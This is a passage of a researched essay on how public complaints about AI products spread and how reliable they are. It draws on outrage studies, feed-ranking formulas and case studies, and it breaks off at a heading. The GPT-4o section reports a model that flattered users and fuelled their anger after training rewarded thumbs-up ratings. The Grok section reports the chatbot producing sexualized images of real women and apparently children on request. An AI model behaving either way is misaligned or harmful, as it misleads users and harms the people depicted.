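McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, compared links from misinformation sources with links from trustworthy ones, using 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. They relied on professional ratings of the websites rather than checking each article. To measure outrage, they counted "angry" reactions on Facebook and looked for outrage in the replies on Twitter.

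Misinformation sources drew more outrage than trustworthy sources on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for misinformation sources. Posts that drew outrage also got more shares, whether or not their source was trustworthy. It is unclear whether outrage increases the sharing of misinformation more than that of trustworthy news. The link between outrage and sharing was stronger for misinformation in two of the Twitter studies, but stronger for trustworthy news in a third. Sharing may also explain some of the outrage, since a widely shared tweet gets more replies and so is more likely to get an angry one.

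The two experiments avoid that problem. In one, 730 people saw 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, half of them likely to provoke outrage. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and about as willing to share false ones as true ones. In the other, 745 people judged the accuracy of such headlines. They could tell true from false to some extent, and outrage had no measurable effect on this ability, but the estimate was so imprecise that outrage could have greatly reduced or greatly improved it.

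People can share claims they would doubt if asked about them. On Facebook, links that drew more anger also got more shares from people who had not opened them, although the same was true of links that drew other emotions. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that someone who shares a false story can always say it would be outrageous if true. Similarly, someone who reposts a screenshot of a chatbot's reply may want to condemn the company without vouching for the screenshot.

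*Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, a 2025 study, gives reason to doubt that anger always makes people share. Participants read tweets that shamed somebody. Those who felt positive emotions were more inclined to share the tweet, but those who felt angry were not. However, participants only said what they would do, and some may have been angry at the person doing the shaming.

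### Retelling a warning

Many people learn of a complaint through someone else's summary. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) studied how such summaries change. They arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account of either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and so on to the eighth position.

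Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as they passed from person to person, while messages about food additives, which the participants dreaded less, showed no clear trend. People who received a more negative message tended to raise their estimate of the risk. Participants who already knew more about the topic passed on a smaller share of negative statements.

Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two at the sixth position. One person received only the previous message, and another also received the original articles. Seeing the articles cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but the new messages were still about as negative. There were only seven chains per topic, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop in negativity. If a company publishes a full account of what its chatbot did, people may get the details right but still pass on an equally frightening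 story.

Unlike these messages, a repost copies the original exactly. On social media, the changes that Jagiello and Hills observed are more likely to come from captions, cropped screenshots and news summaries.

### How a feed selects posts

People can share only what they see, and on large platforms software selects most of it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how X fills its "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,500 posts and predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each one. It multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. In the code that X published in 2023, the main part of the score was:

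score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like

X's ranking formula scores a post by how likely a user is to react to it, and doesn't measure whether the post is true. Suppose the software predicts that a particular user has a 2% chance of replying to a detailed account of a chatbot's fault, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. The post scores 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.34. A one-line insult about the chatbot's maker with no chance of a reply, a 14% chance of a repost and a 40% chance of a like would also score 0.34. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. If the other two weights stayed the same, the detailed account would now score 0.17, half as much as the insult.

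Li and Gao argue that this way of adding up reactions helps unreliable content, because quick likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Among election tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. Li and Gao then simulated the 2023 system and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets. A rule that held a post back until the software predicted enough replies and quotes reduced it much more.

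Their remedy assumes that a reply is a sign of thought, which is doubtful. A reply takes more effort than a like, but many people will make that effort to argue. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on the feed, and users often replied to posts that offended them.

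X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that ranking posts by predicted replies had been the biggest cause of ragebait, posts designed to provoke anger. He said X had since changed the ranking to favour replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The studies from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not describe X's current feed.

The best evidence that software can add anger beyond what users choose still comes from Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the algorithm's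 selection would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. For political tweets the difference was 0.75 standard deviations, and users said they valued the algorithm's political selection less than the newest political tweets.

More anger in a feed does not necessarily make people dislike their political opponents more. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among the 4,965 who completed the study, they found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. They also found that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional media. So when a newspaper checks a viral complaint about AI and finds it exaggerated, its article may reach fewer people than the original post.

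Platforms could rank posts differently with little loss of user activity. Landry, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. Under the alternative rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The number of people who see a complaint therefore depends partly on how platforms choose to rank posts, and the same complaint could get far more shares one month than the next without any change in the AI product.

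### How readers judge the anger

Readers tend to think that people who write angry posts are angrier than they are. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, contacted people within 15 minutes after they tweeted about contentious American politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and guessed. In three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Those who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

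Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated observations in these three studies. All the reported effects remained after Carriere corrected it. A calculation error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effects, but Carriere reanalysed the same data, so they still need to be tested with new participants and other topics.

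Brady and colleagues also tested the effect of reading many such tweets together. They built two feeds from tweets whose writers had reported equal outrage. Observers had greatly overestimated the outrage behind the tweets in the first feed and judged it fairly accurately in the second. On average, readers of the first feed rated the network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among readers of the second. The difference is so large partly because the researchers had picked the tweets that were easiest to misread. In another experiment, readers of the misleading feed considered it more appropriate to post outrage there. If that happens on real platforms, people who overestimate the anger around them will write angrier posts, which the next readers will overestimate in turn.

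The 2023 study could not determine whether readers saw too much anger in the tweets or the people tweeting wrote more angrily than they felt. Either way, an employee who scrolls through a thousand hostile posts about a new model will probably overestimate how upset their authors are.

### Does online outrage achieve anything?

Exaggerated anger may still do some good. Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued in *The Upside of Outrage* (2018) that psychologists had concentrated on the harm outrage does and neglected evidence that it mobilises collective action. A parent who is mildly worried about a chatbot's advice to teenagers will probably do nothing, while a furious one may find other parents, hire a lawyer and write to a legislator.

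William Brady and Molly Crockett replied in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* (2019) that outrage may work less well on social media than offline. Reposting a condemnation takes a second, so it shows less commitment than spending a day at a protest, and some people may feel that they have done their part by reposting. Serious and trivial complaints also compete in the same feed. If there is a new AI scandal every week, it becomes harder to tell which one deserves a campaign.

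The #keep4o protest supports Spring and colleagues' claim that outrage can get results. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, though it may have had other reasons, such as complaints through its own channels. The English-language posts that Lai analysed, from 6 to 14 August 2025, came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each. The whole protest was much larger than this sample, but the case shows how a fairly small group can be very visible.

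A campaign's popularity can also turn onlookers against it. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed 3,377 people racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts together with angry replies. Participants thought worse of the same reply when many other people had joined in, because they felt more sympathy for the person who wrote the offensive post. Even if each rebuke is fair, a thousand together look like bullying. The critics may also be getting angrier. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* links the belief that others condemn a wrongdoer to stronger punitive feelings, and suggests that online shaming could escalate beyond what is best for everyone.

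People may feel less sympathy for OpenAI than for a person who posted something stupid. But anger about AI often falls on individuals, such as an engineer who defended a product or an illustrator suspected of using an image generator. When onlookers see the critics as a mob, they may dismiss a correct complaint.

### From politics to complaints about AI

Some of these findings probably apply to AI products. Likes had about the same effect on people who had tweeted about United Airlines as on those who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, so users can learn that outrage earns likes even outside political disputes. X's formula also adds up predicted reactions the same way for posts about chatbots and posts about elections.

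It is less certain that AI complaints spread for the same reasons. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news media and American politicians. Words about the opposing political side predicted sharing best, and the associated increase in shares was 4.8 times as large as for negative words and 6.7 times as large as for moral-emotional words. A complaint that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of medicine has no opposing side. It may gain one if it becomes part of a dispute between artists and people who use image generators, or between critics of AI and its enthusiasts. Faults that fit an existing dispute may therefore spread further than equally serious faults that don't, but nobody seems to have tested this.

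Other research also suggests caution. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 paper, notes that negative emotion increases sharing more reliably in politics than elsewhere, and that positive news often spreads more widely. Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, found that negativity increases sharing more for public figures than for ordinary users, which may be why some complaints go viral only after a famous person repeats them. Brady and colleagues doubted how far their finding that people overestimate outrage applies to less political subjects.

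Direct studies of complaints about AI have mostly examined their content. The largest is *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and the University of Edinburgh. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found 575,000 about harms from AI. That is one post in ten, but they had chosen the 1,000 communities where such posts were most common. In a check of 50 posts the model had flagged, about 30% were not about AI harm, although a later step was meant to remove such mistakes.

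Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as noisy traces of harm that may give an early warning. Posts about some concerns spiked after an event on a platform, while posts about others, such as privacy and security problems with AI agents, grew steadily. A steady rise seldom produces a day of outrage, so a company that reacts only to spikes could overlook it. The study excluded comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, which makes it better at finding described experiences than at measuring anger.

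Some harms may produce many posts but little outrage. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The most common problem was difficulty controlling one's own chatbot use, including dependency and relapse. Because both communities focus on harm, the figures cannot be used to estimate how common addiction is. But people who blame themselves for a habit and ask strangers how to stop have little reason to write the kind of accusation that goes viral.

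Many posts in a protest over an AI model are about the protest or the company rather than the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the #keep4o movement by theme. About 15% dealt with users' experiences of GPT-4o, another 15% with OpenAI's response and whether users trusted the company, and 11% with the campaign itself. Counting all of them as reports about the model would greatly overestimate how much information they contained.

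These studies of AI did not test why some complaints spread and others don't. For now, the explanation is based mainly on evidence from political posts and the backlash against one airline.

### What a share count measures

One post about a chatbot's fault could get 20,000 shares and another only 200, even if 1% of viewers shared each, because the platform showed the first to two million people and the second to 20,000. Dividing shares by views would make the comparison fairer, but it would still describe only people the platform's software had selected as likely to react.

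The number of times a complaint is shared is very little evidence of its accuracy. McLoughlin and colleagues found that people were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, and some people share links they haven't opened. If an engineer reproduces the reported fault once, that is better evidence that it exists than 20,000 shares.

The number of times a complaint is shared reveals little about how often the problem occurs, since every repost of a screenshot shows the same conversation. Separate first-hand accounts are more informative, especially if they include the date, product version and full exchange, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how much the product was used.

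A share count is also a poor measure of how many people care about a complaint. It can be too high because one person may post many times or run several accounts, and some people share a complaint to mock it, but it can also be too low because many people who care never post. A company can't use shares to estimate what percentage of its users a fault bothered, but it can use a random survey. If 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen users said that the fault had bothered them, the company could estimate that about 3% of all its users felt that way.

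A complaint with 20,000 shares has reached a large audience, and many of those people wanted others to see it. That is a good reason to investigate quickly and to answer in public before people who have seen only the screenshot decide what it means.

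## Hazards that public complaints helped to expose

When a company or an outside researcher investigates a viral complaint, the result can show how much of it was right. Users complained that GPT-4o flattered them, that Grok undressed people in photos, and that Twitter's software cropped Black people out of pictures. Each complaint led to a measurement or an admission. Users had found a real fault in each case, though they did not always understand it.

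### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The company spent two days watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a few days of the fault could affect a great many people.

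OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The cause was probably a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

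Giving more weight to users' ratings can be enough on its own to make a flattering answer beat a frank one. In an invented example, the frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings count for more than a third.

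OpenAI judged its trial on a few users partly by the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the trial were poor evidence that nothing was wrong. The safety tests didn't help either, because they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

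Users' private ratings had therefore rewarded the fault that other users, or perhaps the same ones, complained about in public. One likely reason is that a person who clicks thumbs-up is judging a single answer about their own life, moments after reading it, while someone who sees screenshots from twenty strangers can notice that the model praised all twenty business plans as brilliant. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed this pattern. The complaints are also more credible because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so no announcement had primed users to look for a new personality.

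OpenAI admitted the fault but published no figure for how often the model flattered people or what happened to them afterwards. It is also impossible to isolate the effect of the viral posts. OpenAI wrote that it had monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could include posts on X, thumbs-down clicks and messages to its support staff. It thanked everyone who had spoken up, and the posts may well have sped up the rollback. But the company had already recorded its testers' doubts and might have made the same decision without the posts.

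### Counting Grok's images

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. A user can write an instruction to Grok's account under someone else's photo, and Grok posts the altered picture as a public reply. X introduced a feature for altering real photos on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent. Users told Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis, and victims and regulators protested.

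Digital Camera World noted that Grok had started to refuse such requests after an earlier report about the same problem. The outcry therefore exposed the return of a known fault, and outsiders could measure its scale because the pictures were public.

Two groups separately measured how many sexualized images Grok made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, used data from an analytics company to find that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8. The reporters ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to detect women and the other sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women.

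The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gave a higher estimate, about three million sexualized images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of them probably of children. The centre scaled up both counts to get its estimates. Musk had sued the centre in 2023 over an earlier report about X, so it is useful that a newspaper reached a broadly similar result by another method.

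Sampling error is a minor problem here. If the sample was random, the estimate of three million could be off by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, so its range is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

A bigger uncertainty is what counted as sexualized. The centre included any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A beach holiday photo could qualify, as could the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk posted on December 31. The Independent noted that the centre had not examined the original photos or the users' instructions. The centre therefore couldn't tell which images were edits of real photos, or whether the people in them had agreed.

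Two other counts help to check these figures. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Checking that group by hand, Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the centre's 0.5%. The dates and definitions differ, but the threefold gap is a reason to treat the figure of 23,000 more cautiously than the overall total. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January.

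| Count | Period | What it included | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31 – Jan 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | – |
| Bloomberg | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | – | 6,700 |

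The hourly averages for the first two rows are the totals divided by the length of the period. They differ by less than a factor of two, which is close for such different methods.

None of these counts measures how many people Grok undressed against their will. But even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images had been made without consent, that would be 180,000 in nine days, enough to justify the complaint. There is also some evidence that such cases were common. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok were to somebody else's post, although many of those requests had nothing to do with images.

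X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 and announced tighter restrictions the following week. After these changes, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. About 50,000 contained a Grok-generated image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,000, in which a user had explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. In all but 57 of the confirmed cases, the user referred to the person pictured as someone else, which suggests but doesn't prove a lack of consent.

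Part of the drop from 41% or more to 3% must come from the much narrower definition that Fontana and colleagues used, rather than from the outcry. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases. In September, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned material.

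### Did attention spread the abuse?

Grok made far more of these images once they became a craze. The Quint, an Indian news site, dated the first of the recent requests that Grok fulfilled to December 17. Such requests became more frequent on December 27 and numbered in the hundreds by December 30. Musk posted the bikini picture on December 31. Conger and colleagues found that Grok generated 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's post, and fourteen times as many in the nine days that began with it.

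Imitation was easy because Grok's reply appeared directly below the instruction that had produced it, so anyone who saw a picture could also see how to make another. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images from one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated wording. That looks like copying, but the researchers found the requests by searching for keywords, which would make them look more uniform than they were.

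Attention to the trend therefore almost certainly spread the abuse, but that does not show that the outrage did. Musk's post was a joke, not a complaint, and the new feature made editing easier at almost the same time. The surge also began before the protest peaked. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, described a flood of complaints on January 3. Some people surely learned of the feature from a post condemning it, but nobody has published a count.

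The protest also probably helped end the surge. At the centre's estimated rate, Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualized images a day. If public pressure brought the January 8 restriction forward by a day, it prevented most of a day's output, though paying users could still make images. Angry posts would have cancelled that benefit only if they inspired a similar number of new images, which is possible but would require many people to take a denunciation as a suggestion. Critics can lower the risk by describing the fault without reposting the victim's picture or the exact instruction.

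### Twitter's photo cropping

The best-measured viral complaint is an older one about a much simpler system. Twitter (now X) cropped large photos to fit its timeline. Its software gave each part of a photo a saliency score, a prediction of how likely people were to look there, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 a white user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the white user. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how users then tested the preview. The original user swapped the two faces and got the same result. Someone else put Mitch McConnell, a white American senator, at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When another user suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, somebody swapped the ties,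 and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

Twitter said in its first reply, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), that its tests had shown no racial or gender bias. Before releasing the cropping software, it had placed two faces side by side 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black, and recorded which face scored higher. But a test of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the software actually chose the white face 54% of the time, the test would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 trials to raise that chance to four in five.

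A larger study by three Twitter employees found a difference of exactly this kind. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photos of celebrities labelled by race and gender. They joined two randomly chosen photos side by side, noted which person the software favoured, and repeated this 10,000 times for every pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to one point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the results as distances from an even split:

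| Comparison | Software favoured | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white people | White people | 4 points |
| Black and white women | White women | 7 points |
| Black and white men | White men | 2 points |
| Men and women | Women | 8 points |

The complaint about race was right about the direction of the bias, but the viral pictures suggested a far stronger preference than 54 to 46. The software always gave the same picture the same scores and cropped around the highest one, however narrow the lead, so a tiny difference in score could make it choose McConnell every time. Users who tested that pair repeatedly were learning about two particular photos, not about Black and white people in general. With a 54–46 split, the software would favour the Black person in 460 of every 1,000 random pairs, but few people would post those results as evidence of bias.

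The racial difference also depended on the pictures. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. One user had tested 92 pairs of faces on a white background and found that the software favoured the Black faces, though a test that small could easily mislead. Yee and colleagues suspected that the software was reacting to contrast, since most of their celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. They added that this would not excuse the unequal treatment.

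An earlier complaint about the same software attracted far less attention. In January 2019 a user pointed out that Twitter had cropped a picture of four AI researchers to include both men's heads but cut off both women's, leaving their chests in view. Yee and colleagues later checked 100 photos of each gender and found that at most three crops per hundred missed the head, usually because of something in the photo such as a number on a sports shirt. Twitter concluded that it had no evidence of the problem.

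In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested the kind of photo that had drawn complaints, using 336 full-length pictures of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of walls covered with logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) to focus on the body, usually because it was reacting to a logo behind the woman or something she was wearing rather than her body as such. Google's software nearly always kept the face in the same photos, and Apple's always did. The women who complained were therefore right about what happened to their pictures, but the suspected reason, that the software had learned to focus on women's bodies, was probably wrong. Twitter's random sample had missed the problem because it contained too few photos of this kind.

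Twitter removed the automatic crop in May 2021, reasoning that people should decide for themselves how their photos appear. That would have been a good argument even if the study had found an even split. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) attributes much of the decision to the publicity around users' tests.

### Why users could find these faults

People could show each other evidence of all three faults. Grok's pictures and Twitter's crops were public from the start. ChatGPT's conversations were private, but users could share flattering answers as screenshots. Public output also let outsiders measure how common a fault was. A newspaper could sample Grok's images, while only OpenAI could have measured how often ChatGPT flattered people that week.

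Strangers could also reproduce the failure, a test that tends to separate common faults from rare ones. A person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one conversation in 20, but only a 0.2% chance of seeing one that appears in one in 10,000. A large crowd may still come across a rare fault, but most people who check will find nothing and may decide that the original poster made it up. A fault that depends on a long private history with a chatbot is even harder to confirm, because nobody else can recreate that history.

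A single change had exposed many people to each fault at once, so users could recognise their own experience in someone else's post. When a fault affects only people with a rare illness or speakers of a small language, fewer people can recognise it, and they may not know one another.

Finally, the company's own checks had left a gap. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and Twitter's test for bias was too small. xAI's case is less clear. The company had already received a warning about undressed photos, so it may have known of the danger but lacked adequate safeguards. Public complaints add most when developers have not looked for a fault or have looked in the wrong place, and least when a good test has already measured it.

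These conditions come from complaints that turned out to be largely right. Estimating how often a complaint that meets them is right would also require examining complaints that turned out to be wrong.

### Complaints that met the conditions and misled

In one such failure, complaints about Twitter's image cropping gave the wrong impression of its gender bias. Besides the complaints about race, Twitter had received examples in which its software chose a man over a woman. The crops were public, anyone could repeat the test, everyone used the same software, and the company's earlier test had found nothing. Yet the large study showed that the software favoured women, by 58 to 42. The examples were probably genuine, since the software would choose the man in 42 of every 100 random comparisons, but they showed the less common result.

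A dispute over Yelp, an American business review site, may be another example. From 2011, small business owners reported that Yelp's sales staff had phoned them to sell advertising and that, after they refused, the site hid some of their favourable reviews. They compared notes on Yelp's own forum, tested different explanations and concluded that Yelp was punishing them. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing*, almost 700 lawsuits followed but ultimately failed.

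A lawsuit can fail for legal reasons even if its factual claims are true, so the verdicts don't prove the owners wrong. But their evidence was weaker than it looked, because Yelp routinely filtered out reviews that seemed fake. Suppose it hid a good review from one business in ten each month, whether or not the business advertised, and its staff phoned 50,000 owners who declined to advertise. About 5,000 of them would lose a good review within a month of the call by coincidence. Owners in different cities would independently notice that they had refused to advertise and then lost a review, and each new account would seem to confirm the others.

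To tell whether Yelp had punished these owners or they had lost reviews by coincidence, someone would have had to compare them with similar owners whom Yelp had never phoned. A forum full of people who had refused to advertise and then lost reviews could not provide that comparison, no matter how many of them joined.

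## Harms that get too much attention and harms that get too little

The Yelp owners may have been wrong about why their reviews disappeared. People can also be right that a harm exists but wrong about how it ranks beside other harms. They may rank it too high because it is vivid, or too low because hardly anyone sees it. Checking a ranking requires exposure figures, which exist for a few AI products and for some automated systems that governments and hospitals have used.

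### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works well when frequent events are the most memorable, but fails when an event is memorable for another reason, such as a gruesome picture or a week of headlines.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one experiment, they told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from the other causes. On average, participants estimated 863 deaths from floods and 769 from asthma. The recorded figures were 205 and 1,886, so asthma killed about nine times as many people as floods. In general, participants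 overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Telling people to avoid such biases did not help.

A local newspaper's coverage was skewed too. Over a year it reported 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. For decades, textbooks cited these results as proof that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk.

The evidence that people overestimate dramatic deaths is weaker than its reputation. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much space to dramatic deaths in all three datasets. But people reliably overestimated how common these deaths were only in the 1978 data, and the combined evidence was against such a bias. People seemed to rely on deaths among those they knew rather than on deaths in the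 news.

The news still covers some causes of death out of proportion to how many people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many people in the United States died from each of 15 causes with how much coverage each cause got in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage.

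Skewed news need not skew people's beliefs if they have better evidence, such as what has happened to people they know. Most adults know somebody with heart disease, but few know anyone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged. Pachur did not study AI, but if the explanation is right, headlines and screenshots should influence people most when a product is new and their friends have little experience of it.

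### How a belief gathers followers

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how one memorable case can dominate a public debate. In an availability cascade, each person who voices a belief makes it more familiar, and so more plausible, to others. Two processes drive it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what they expect will earn approval, or keep quiet to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately believe.

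A standard model from economics shows how little evidence an informational cascade can contain. Suppose users of an AI assistant decide one after another whether to post that it has become worse. At the start, it is equally likely that the assistant has become worse or that it hasn't. Each user's own experience points to the truth 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier posts. If the first two users say the assistant has become worse, the third will agree even if it has worked well for them, because two experiences outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand such posts contain no more evidence than the first two.

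The first two users are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree and cancel each other out, and the next two effectively start again. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or about 16%, however many people join it. If 1,000 users had each reported their own experience without seeing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

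Each user in this model behaves sensibly, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade is not irrational. Fear of disapproval also keeps some people from sharing evidence that could correct the cascade. An illustrator who thinks an accusation against an image generator is false may not say so in a forum full of other illustrators. Readers will see agreement and cannot tell how many people kept quiet.

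Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, start cascades on purpose. Their examples include companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups that point to Chernobyl. Such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem. The article's main cases are scares that Kuran and Sunstein considered excessive, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, so they can't show how often cascades mislead people. In the model, the crowd is right 84% of the time, so a cascade is a reason to measure a harm rather than dismiss it.

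### Glue, rocks and wrong dates

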